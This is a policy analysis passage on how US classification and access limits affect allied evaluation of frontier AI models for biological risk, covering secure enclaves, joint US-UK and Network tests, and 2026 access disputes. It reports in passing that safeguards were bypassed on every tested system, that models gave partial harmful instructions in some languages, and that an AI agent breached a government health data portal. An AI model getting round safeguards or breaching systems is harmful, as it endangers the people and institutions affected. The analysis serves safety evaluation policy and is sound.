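The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term and could help with monitoring the virus. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect public health, and would therefore cooperate less. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone cause harm. They doubted it would bring much benefit soon, because existing monitoring was too weak to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

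The lack of a restricted option was one important reason for the reversal, but the board had also seen clearer papers and new information about the virus, and had received a classified security briefing. Both sides still agreed that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive research with people who had a legitimate need for it.

The same problem could keep an AI biological risk finding secret. Scientists and journals held the flu research and wanted to publish it, so it became public when restricted sharing failed. CAISI's finding would be held by a government that could classify it. If officials found no lawful way to tell some foreign experts and not others, they would probably tell none of them.

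The US government had only about three months between the first request to the journals and the second vote, and the hypothetical case allows half that. CAISI would therefore need a sharing system in place before its testers found anything alarming. It should also check in advance whether export controls apply to unclassified test questions and elicitation methods. A recipient's government might have its own rules about sending the resulting data back.

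### Testing without handing over the questions

A partner may be able to learn what it needs without receiving any sensitive documents. Suppose South Korean officials want to know how a Korean developer's new model performs on CAISI's Secret questions. The developer could send CAISI a copy of the model to run on a secure government system. CAISI would return only a score or a risk level, so no one in South Korea would need to see the questions.

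This would keep the questions safe, but the developer would have to trust a foreign government with its model, and Korean officials would have to accept a result they could not check. The score might still need a release decision if it revealed something classified. CAISI could make the result more convincing by also running harmless questions that the Koreans had chosen and already knew the answers to.

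Privacy-preserving evaluation aims to reduce how much the tester and the developer need to trust each other. One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. The enclave can also produce proof of which software it is running. The tester sends in the questions and the developer sends in the model, but neither sees what the other sent.

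OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose, tried the method in a small pilot with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of UK AISI's confidential questions.

Each organisation first provided a fake version of its material. A researcher used the fakes to write the test program, and both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The real material then went into the enclave through an encrypted connection. Only the authorised researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down and erased what remained.

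Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. The transfer, the test and the return of the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The rest was human work, which would take far longer if government lawyers and security officers had to approve the use of Secret questions.

The pilot did not hide the model's architecture (its internal design), which a commercial developer might not want to reveal. A large model could need many connected processors, and the timing of messages between them might leak information about the model. Users must also trust whoever verifies the enclave, which in the pilot was Microsoft and NVIDIA, although another organisation could do it.

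For Secret questions, CAISI would need an accredited system instead of the commercial cloud that the pilot used. Its staff would also have to check that the test program could not include the questions or the model's answers in its results.

CAISI has started to study such methods. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the agreement covers evaluations where the data, model or test must remain confidential, including for national security reasons. The announcement does not mention foreign partners or biological tests. It describes research that may inform voluntary standards, so an ally could not yet rely on these methods for a warning.

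If the technology matures, it would work best for the aggregate score. Japan's institute could check a Japanese model against American questions and learn whether the model needed closer study. An enclave could not replace the uplift study, so Japanese testers would still have to recruit their own volunteers or rely on what CAISI was willing to tell them.

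## Running joint evaluations when some of the evidence is classified

Governments can also test a model together, so each can check the others' work before anyone sends a warning. The United States and the UK jointly tested two American models in late 2024 and included biology both times. The Network has published three joint exercises, none of them on biological risk. No published joint evaluation is known to have used classified questions, so the institutes' joint work on unclassified questions is the best guide to what classification would disrupt.

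### The US-UK test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The American and British institutes carried out their first joint evaluation in autumn 2024, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called, and UK AISI had access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developed by the American company Anthropic, for a limited period before its release on 22 October. The tests covered four areas: biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. They gave Anthropic their first findings before the release.

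For biology, the American testers used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. They compared the new model with its predecessor, two OpenAI models and PhD-level human experts on five of the eight categories. The experts had used outside tools for the questions on sequences and cloning, so the testers gave the models a programming tool with software for biological data.

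| Category | Questions | What they test | New model compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 600 | Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better, with tools |
| Cloning | 33 | Planning molecular cloning in several steps | Significantly weaker, with tools |
| Protocols | 108 | Understanding and correcting laboratory procedures | Significantly weaker |
| Figures | 181 | Interpreting figures in research papers | Significantly weaker |
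| Tables | 244 | Interpreting tables in research papers | About the same |

The tools changed the conclusion about sequences. Without them, the model scored well below the experts on the same questions. A foreign institute that repeated the test without the tools would have reported that the model was much less capable.

Because the models had to answer every question, the testers also had to decide how to score the ones the experts skipped. They credited the experts with the success rate of a random guess on each. Another institute could reasonably have chosen a different rule and found a different gap between the models and the experts.

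Readers can learn little about weapons from these results, because the American testers looked only at practical research tasks. The testers listed knowledge of biological weapons as a subject for future tests, and also recommended open-ended questions and laboratory uplift studies.

UK AISI did not publish its biology findings and gave no reason. It may have wanted to protect its test questions or to honour a promise to Anthropic, so the omission is not evidence that Britain classified the findings. The case shows that two governments can publish a joint report that leaves out some of one partner's findings, but outside readers cannot tell whether the British findings agreed with the American ones.

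The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and the report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on that model also covered biology.

### What the Network has tested

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for every joint exercise that the Network had published by October 2026. They found three and recorded what each member did in them.

| Published | Subjects | Models | Leaders | Other members recorded as running models |
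|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Languages, academic knowledge, invented answers | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore | None named |
| February 2025 | Safety in ten languages, cyber attacks | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B for the language tests | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia |
| July 2025 | Data leakage, fraud, cyber attacks | Unnamed models acting as agents | Singapore, UK | Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

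*Global Collaboration on AI Safety Launched with Inaugural Convening in San Francisco* (Werner, 2024) gives the subjects of the 2024 exercise. The exercise's questions on academic knowledge may have included some textbook biology, but a good score on those would not show that a model could help someone cause harm. The other two exercises did not cover biology.

The 2025 agent exercise tested AI systems that can use tools and carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that members chose fraud because criminals already use AI to write phishing emails, and data leakage because personal assistants and customer service agents handle private information. It does not say why members left out biology.

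There are two plausible reasons the exercise left out biology. First, it was meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), and members could do that with less dangerous subjects. Second, members relied on material that everyone could see, which would be much harder in biology because the most informative questions may be too dangerous to circulate. Of the 158 tasks listed for leakage and fraud, 148 came from public datasets and Kenya wrote the other ten. No member has publicly given classification as the reason.

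Network members added no new joint test at their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. UK AISI says they will work next on further guidance, particularly for agents. CAISI would therefore have no existing biological exercise to build on, and would be returning to joint testing after the United States missed the 2025 agent exercise.

### A joint biological evaluation, stage by stage

Suppose CAISI invites the UK, Japan and Singapore to help test the hypothetical model. Some of the test questions are classified Secret, and of the invited testers, only the British may see them.

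The partners begin by choosing tasks. In the agent exercise, members could read one another's tasks, translate them and argue about what counted as safe behaviour. Japanese testers without access to the Secret questions could not spot a wrong answer or notice that ten questions tested the same skill. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to inspect test questions by hand where possible.

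All four partners could still agree on the general skill to measure, how difficult the questions should be and which human experts to compare the model with. UK AISI's 2024 cyber tests are a useful precedent. Although 32 of the 47 tasks were private, the joint report described how experts had rated the tasks' difficulty, gave the model's success rate at different levels and summarised several tasks in a sentence. A report on biological tests would have to be vaguer to avoid helping an attacker.

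Keeping test questions secret also makes a high score better evidence of ability, because the questions are less likely to have been in the model's training data.

For an uplift study, the partners could agree on how to recruit volunteers, how long to let them practise with the model and what the comparison group may use. Singapore could then run the study on a less sensitive laboratory task while CAISI used the dangerous one. If Singapore also found a large uplift, that would support the American result without repeating it.

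A developer can give several institutes access to a model, but classification may lead the institutes to test different versions. For example, CAISI might run the Secret questions on a copy in an accredited system while Singapore used the developer's ordinary online service, where engineers had just strengthened the safeguards. In 2024 the American and British institutes warned that tests of an updated model might give different results. The partners would therefore need to record the exact version, its settings and whether its safeguards were on. They could do this without revealing any questions, although the developer might have to agree.

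Elicitation methods are harder to share completely. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators who refine their prompts should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the result. For prompts that draw out dangerous answers, that record would be about as sensitive as the prompts. CAISI could show it to UK AISI but not to the other institutes.

But much of elicitation is ordinary engineering. In 2024 the American testers ran trials, read the logs and found that the model made errors when using the biology software, such as entering text in the wrong format. They adjusted the tools before running the full test. CAISI could share a fix like that with all its partners, along with the tools it used and the number of attempts it allowed the model. Each institute could then check its set-up on harmless biology questions.

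A computer can score multiple-choice questions with only an answer key, but testers score open-ended ones with a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. A rubric for a weapons question could amount to instructions, so only biologists with security clearances could check the scores, and any AI model that helped with grading would have to run on a secure system.

Human checks matter because automated graders make many mistakes. Adan and colleagues report that graders in the agent exercise disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model. The Japanese and Singaporean testers could run the same grader on unclassified biology questions and count its errors. CAISI should treat that count as a minimum, because a grader that does well on ordinary biology might still misgrade answers to specialist weapons questions.

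When the partners interpret the results, those with clearance may have information that makes an unremarkable score alarming. Suppose the model helps with one difficult step, and intelligence shows that a group has failed at that step. British officials who had seen the intelligence would want to act quickly. Japanese officials who had seen only the score might think the British were overreacting.

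According to UK AISI, network members in February 2026 listed as an open question whether evaluations should use risk models, which describe how a measured ability could lead to harm. For a biological test, the partners could avoid some arguments by agreeing beforehand, in unclassified terms, on what result would make each government act. Japanese officials would then know when the model had passed the agreed threshold, even if they could not see all the evidence. The French institute has similarly advised evaluators with limited resources to work out first which results would change their next step.

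Classification conflicts most openly with the Network's principles when members report results. Members agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but a test with Secret questions is not transparent or repeatable for a member that cannot see them. Members also agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, which makes a partial report possible. CAISI could leave out the classified test and publish the rest, much as UK AISI left out biology in 2024. The report should list which governments saw the missing evidence, or readers may assume that every institute named on the cover had checked it.

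### Two secret tests of one model

Secrecy can prevent partners from comparing their scores, even if they all test the same model carefully. Suppose CAISI and Japan's institute each write 100 Secret questions that they can't show each other. The model gets 60% on the American set and 68% on the Japanese one.

The standard error of a score measures how much the score would typically vary across different samples of similar questions. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is approximately √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 4.9 percentage points for the American result and 4.7 for the Japanese one. The standard error of the gap between them is √(4.9² + 4.7²), or about 6.8 points.

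The 8-point gap is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both kinds of question, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time. With 100 questions each, the gap would have to be about 13 points to pass the usual 95% test. If each institute wrote about 275 questions, an 8-point gap would just pass.

A larger gap, or more questions, could rule out chance as the likely cause but would not identify the actual cause. The Japanese questions might be easier, Japan's testers might have used better prompts, or their grader might have been more generous. If the questions were unclassified, the institutes could swap sets and run the tests again.

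Institutes in Singapore and South Korea have shown how much a testing set-up can matter even when the tasks are the same. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI agents on 12 everyday tasks, such as arranging a meeting without revealing private notes to outsiders. Both institutes used the same agents, scoring criteria and grading model, but each built its own testing software.

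On the six tasks Singapore designed, one agent finished 58.3% of its 60 runs correctly and safely at the Singaporean institute, but 35.0% of its 60 runs at the Korean one. The institutes gave the agents different versions of the tools and different ways to ask a simulated user for help. On the Korean tasks, a different agent met the most correctness criteria at each institute.

The two institutes reviewed the results together, which let them look for causes in the records of what the agents had done. If the tasks had been classified and the institutes had not been allowed to share them, they would have had little more than two percentages to compare. The study tested agents on office work, and results on a multiple-choice biology test might vary less. Still, a 23-point difference on shared tasks is a good reason to distrust small differences between results from secret tests.

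CAISI and Japan's institute could make their scores easier to compare by testing an older public model on both Secret sets. If the older model got 45% on the American questions and 53% on the Japanese ones, the new model would be 15 points better on each set, and the Japanese questions would probably be easier. Each institute would have to release only one extra number.

With this method, the institutes cannot tell whether a higher score comes from easier questions or from a better set-up that helps both models equally. To find out, they could also run a common set of harmless questions. If Japan's set-up again produced a higher score, the cause would probably be its prompts or its grading. The check would be incomplete, because these questions would not test weapons knowledge.

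A third government that both institutes trusted could make a better comparison. If the United States and Japan agreed, cleared British testers could run both Secret question sets with the same set-up, then tell each institute whether its questions were easier, without showing it the other's.

### What the EU would lose

The EU would mainly lose evidence it could use to enforce its own law. The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand documents and evaluate models itself. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine a developer that does not comply. Before fining a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond.

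A secret American result would be a weak basis for such a decision, as two 2013 judgments by the EU's Court of Justice show. In *Kadi II*, the EU had imposed sanctions on Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had linked him to terrorism. The court ruled that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons given for the sanctions has a sound factual basis. Security concerns could justify keeping some evidence from Kadi, but if the authorities could not show it even to the judges, the judges had to decide using only the evidence they had.

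The other case, *ZZ*, concerned a French and Algerian national whom the UK had refused to admit on security grounds. The court ruled that the authorities had to tell him at least the essence of the case against him, even if they kept the evidence secret.

In the hypothetical case, the AI Office might receive a tearline with the finding that the model gives novices a large advantage. If the office restricted the model for that reason and the developer challenged the restriction in court, the Commission would have to defend it. Without American permission, the Commission could not show the test questions to the developer or the judges. A one-paragraph summary might satisfy the duty in *ZZ* to give the essence of the case, but the judges could still find that it did not prove the danger.

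Neither judgment concerned AI or the safety of a company's product, so it is uncertain how strictly a court would apply them. But the EU's own standards for evidence support the same conclusion. According to the Network's guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. The AI Office could hardly rely on an American test that it could not show to be reproducible.

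The office would do better to use the American warning as a lead and collect its own evidence. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety, and one of the contracts covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A contractor's biological questions might also need protection, but the Commission would control them and could decide what to show a court. CAISI could improve those tests by explaining its general elicitation method, without having to add any of its own questions to the EU's case file.

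The AI Office would depend heavily on such help. Adan and colleagues found that the Office ran cyber tests in the 2025 exercise but had no recorded role in designing new tests in any of the three exercises. A contractor starting from nothing would struggle to produce reliable biological evidence in the six weeks before the model's release.

### What Canada, Japan and Singapore would lose

Canada's intelligence agencies could learn of the hypothetical finding through Five Eyes without the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a civil body, knowing about it. The institute advises developers, so it might tell one of them that a similar model looked safe.

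The institute has also had a limited role in the Network's tests. In the language and agent exercises, its staff translated material, checked answers and analysed results, but the reports do not record them running any models. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Canada had chosen this role. A Canadian scientist who was later cleared to see the American questions might still need help to repeat the test.

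Canada could get some of that help from the UK. Under the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, the two countries planned to share testing expertise, exchange staff and give joint research projects access to British computing power. If a few Canadian testers obtained clearances and American approval, they could work on a classified test at UK AISI.

Japan and Singapore have the opposite problem, because they have led more of the Network's testing than Canada has but are outside Five Eyes. Only Singapore and the UK led and ran tests in all three exercises. Japan helped lead the 2025 language tests, translated the questions into ten languages and ran its own tests. In a classified biological evaluation, both countries could end up reviewing summaries of work that others designed and ran.

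Limiting joint evaluations to Five Eyes would also deprive the United States of other Network members' practical experience. Adan and colleagues record 13 occasions on which an institute ran models in a Network exercise, and members outside Five Eyes account for seven of them. The reports may not mention every contribution, but they suggest that these members have about half of the Network's experience.

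In the 2025 language tests, for example, the automated grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. Models also sometimes added a warning to a Kiswahili answer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. A team that tested the hypothetical model only in English might miss a similar weakness in its biological safeguards. CAISI could ask Japanese, Kenyan and Singaporean testers to look for such weaknesses using harmless questions, and cleared staff could then check whether the same weaknesses appeared with dangerous questions.

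If Japan and Singapore were regularly left out of biological testing, they might build a separate programme. Singapore and South Korea have already run a detailed evaluation together without the United States or the UK. An independent biological test would be a valuable check on the American one. But if its results were also secret, governments would still have to compare two scores without seeing the questions.

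### The case for a small cleared group

Supporters of a small group can reply that a more widely shared test of biological risk would be too weak to be useful. Ten governments could safely share questions about ordinary laboratory work, but a model's score on those might not show whether it has the knowledge needed for a weapon. A cleared team could ask directly about the dangerous steps and use experts from weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told FedScoop that much of the expertise on national security risks is inside governments.

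A small group should also be faster. CAISI and UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their first findings before the model's release. The agent exercise, by contrast, required translations into eight languages and human checks in each. Its members were studying methods and had no reason to rush, but the same process would be hard to fit into six weeks.

The argument about realism is strong for weapons-related questions but much weaker for the rest of the evaluation, because partners can improve a grader, find a software error or test safeguards in another language without those questions. The two institutes that tested Claude also warned that, because their time was limited, real users would probably find better techniques and more ways past the safeguards, some of which extra testers could have found first.

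A small cleared team might also take longer than a larger group using unclassified questions. The 2024 test is evidence that two institutes can work quickly, but the American biology test used public questions. A classified test would require clearances, secure computers and foreign disclosure decisions, which would cause delays.

CAISI and its partners could settle much of this by comparing the two approaches on models that are already public, where a delay would do little harm. A cleared American and British team could test ten models with Secret questions. Japan, Singapore and other members could test the same ten with unclassified questions about related skills, without seeing the cleared team's results.

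If both groups judged the same models to be dangerous, most members could rely on the unclassified test for an early warning. If the cleared team found serious dangers that the wider group missed, the case for a small group would be much stronger. The organisers should test enough dangerous models to make the comparison informative, since the two groups could easily agree about harmless ones.

They should also measure how long each group took from first access to produce a warning that ministers could use. To find out whether more reviewers catch more mistakes, they could plant the same scoring error in both tests and see who notices it. The cleared team could seek permission to release only the number of dangerous models that the wider group missed, without revealing its scores for individual models.

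## How US secrecy and access limits affected allied testing in 2026

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two American developers to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, even though the UK would be the obvious first partner in any small cleared group. Over the previous four months, the Trump administration had given its security agencies a larger role in model testing and told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Officials gave mostly cyber security reasons, but without access to a model, UK AISI cannot test it for biological risks either.

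### May to August

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. CAISI said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. Such models are useful in biology because testers can't measure what a model knows if it refuses to answer dangerous questions. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, where CAISI could ask a model questions classified Secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements, so CAISI now had agreements with five developers, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* noted.

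The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters found the dead link, and the department gave no explanation, according to Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order (in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

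President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

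The order does not mention biology, foreign governments or the Network. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners, so it is unclear whether a foreign testing institute could qualify.

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

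The next restriction applied to the models themselves. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 13 June that the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Bloomberg reported in Business Standard that the government had barred Anthropic from releasing them to any foreign national. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department was allowing the company to restore them.

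CAISI had little influence on that decision, although it belongs to the department that formally made it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. By its account, CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline. An ally with a good relationship with CAISI's scientists could therefore still have lost its access.

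The administration finished the voluntary testing framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it. It was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. A foreign government could therefore see a new American model go on sale without knowing whether US agencies had examined it.

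### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only for approved organisations, which did not include UK AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

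In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to The Indian Express' account of the letter in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. De Zoete also said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

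The dispute grew on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

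The official's account is compatible with the British test of Astra, because OpenAI had submitted Astra for US review and UK AISI may have received it afterwards. If so, the policy would give the UK access after the US rather than deny it access.

It is less certain that the White House caused the exclusion from Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* describes Anthropic as apparently following the request, but the only explanation it quotes from the company is that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic could have restricted access for its own commercial or security reasons.

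The White House had reversed its position by 12 October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan announced that day that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

His statement left the matter partly unresolved because he did not list all the models, and the one he named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. He was "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He did not confirm that the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

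### Classifying, withholding and not publishing

Classifying a finding, withholding a model and ceasing to publish are separate decisions, and each deprives allies of something different. Press accounts tend to treat them as one story about secrecy.

| Decision | What an ally loses | What it can still do | Known example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a finding | The result, unless US officials approve its release | Test the model itself | The NSA's cyber benchmark; no public example in biology |
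| Withhold a model | The chance to test before release | Ask for US results, and test the public version later | The reported request concerning UK AISI |
| Stop publishing | Results that anyone could read | Ask for them privately, or use reports by UK AISI and developers | CAISI's model assessments since June |

Withholding a model from a capable ally can leave it knowing less than classifying the findings would. If CAISI classified the hypothetical uplift result, UK AISI could still run its own study, but only if it had access to the model.

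Withholding also has fewer formal safeguards than classification. Officials can classify information only if they judge that disclosing it could damage national security, and their decision can be challenged. The September request apparently went from a White House office to two companies, with no published criteria and no way for the UK to appeal. The companies could in principle have refused, but developers that need the government's goodwill have a strong reason to comply.

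How much British testers lose also depends on what access they have after a model's launch. Once the developer releases a model to the public, UK AISI can use it like any other customer. That may be enough to check how well the safeguards work, but not to measure the full extent of the model's knowledge, for which testers may need the version with reduced safeguards. Testing after release is also too late to give a warning before it.

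The publication halt most harms countries that have no private channel to Washington. UK AISI has a memorandum of understanding with CAISI on research and testing, so its staff can ask CAISI for unpublished results. Kenyan officials, by contrast, might have relied on a public report. The halt does not classify any results, so CAISI could still send Kenya an unclassified warning if its superiors agreed.

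The centre still publishes some material. On 16 October it issued guidance with the NSA and the US cyber security agency on handling incidents in which AI agents act without instructions, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new official term for AI. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Allies can therefore still learn from the US how to run an uplift study, but they can't learn the results of US studies on particular models.

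The people who decide on these matters keep changing. In early November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A foreign institute's informal understanding with one director may therefore not last until the next model release. Members of Congress had asked in August why the public assessments had stopped.

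### What the episode shows about biology

There is no publicly known case of the United States refusing to share a classified AI biological finding with an ally. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because both the finding and the refusal would probably be secret. Without a known case, the events of 2026 cannot show how US officials would respond to an ally's request for such a finding.

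The US government's stated reasons had little to do with biology. The White House wanted the September review so that it could secure US systems before partners received the models, according to CNA's summary of a Politico report. For the June export controls, the government cited national security in general, and the Congressional Research Service describes the model involved as having advanced cyber capabilities.

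Restricting access to a model because of its cyber capabilities can also stop biological testing, since both kinds of test need the same model. The 2024 US-UK evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, covered both. If the White House held back a model over its hacking ability, British biologists would also have to wait to test it.

If US agencies used the full 30 days allowed by the voluntary framework and shared the hypothetical model only afterwards, UK AISI would have 12 of the original 42 days left. The actual dispute lasted at least 18 days, from Politico's report to Narayan's announcement. That is long enough to prevent a careful uplift study, which needs time to recruit and train volunteers, but perhaps not a quick test with prepared questions.

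The argument for reviewing models at home first is also weaker for biology than for cybersecurity. If American testers discover that a model can break into a common program, engineers may be able to fix the program before foreign testers receive the model. But nobody can produce and distribute a vaccine in 30 days if the testers find that a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. The developer could strengthen the model's safeguards in that time, but British testers could help. Transformer reported in July that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety documents for recent models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

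US officials might also want to delay access so that they can decide how sensitive a biological result is before a foreign institute can find and publish it, although they have not said so publicly. This would be a reasonable concern about a bypass that works on many models. CAISI could address it without delaying access if it and UK AISI agreed before testing began not to publish for a fixed period.

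A developer could also separate the two risks by giving British testers a version that refused advanced cyber requests but answered biological ones. US officials would still have to trust the testers not to look for a way round the cyber restrictions. UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

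Some information about biological risks still reached the public. In September Anthropic reported that it had stopped several attempts by scientists to use Claude, its AI model, for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Any government could read the report, whatever its relations with Washington. In May, before the publication halt, NIST had revived a chemical and biological security group within its consortium of outside organisations. According to NIST, the group shares approaches to measurement and evaluation. This could spread better testing methods, but it is a poor substitute for a warning about a specific model.

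A different part of the government may make a future decision on biology. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, with 120 days to make recommendations. Its remit includes biosecurity, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Intelligence officials already have rules for releasing information to other countries, but they are also more used to treating a finding as secret from the start.

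### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration's best argument is that some models have become dangerous to test carelessly. Australia disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June. The breach gives the White House a real reason to protect American systems before such a model is shared more widely. It also gives allies a reason to test early, because the breached system belonged to one of them.

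The official who defended the September request also gave the simpler reason that OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. This could justify letting US testers go first, but it doesn't establish when allies should be allowed to test, and without a deadline a short security review could become an indefinite ban.

Officials have defended the wider changes as coordination. A White House spokeswoman called the administration's AI programme a "whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation. The Associated Press also reported the view that closer contact with the president's office could bring more attention and money to the testing centre, which has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

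Critics worry that political officials could alter or suppress inconvenient results, which would affect allies too. If the White House softened CAISI's account of the hypothetical uplift result to protect an American company, a British minister who received only a summary might not notice.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, concentrates on the NSA's position. Under Executive Order 14409, the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. Liu argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch an error. She makes two proposals:

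- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision.
- NIST, in consultation with the NSA and the cyber security agency, would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

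Liu accepts that outside assessors would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. Her proposals concern cyber tests, though the first would also suit a classified biological benchmark. An ally that received only a risk level would have more reason to believe it if outside assessors had checked the test. Their review could delay the warning, so ideally they would examine the benchmark before CAISI used it on a new model.

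Published partner criteria would help the UK only if they covered foreign testing institutes. The order currently links trusted partners to the security of critical infrastructure. NIST could add a category for allied governments that sets out the security they must provide, the kinds of test they may run and the maximum time they can expect to wait. UK AISI would then know which requirements it had to meet, and a developer could give it a model without guessing what the White House would accept.

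The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the administration to publish the August framework. The administration could release the procedure and keep the test questions secret. Allies could then find out which risks the reviews cover, even if they received no results. They currently cannot tell whether an American review of a new model includes biology.

### British capacity

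The British government has responded by spending more on its own institutions. In October it announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The institute already publishes the kind of results that CAISI now withholds. In December 2025 it reported that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done.

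The largest new commitment in biology is £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, described in WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Of this, £100 million is for setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, and £65 million is for monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures.

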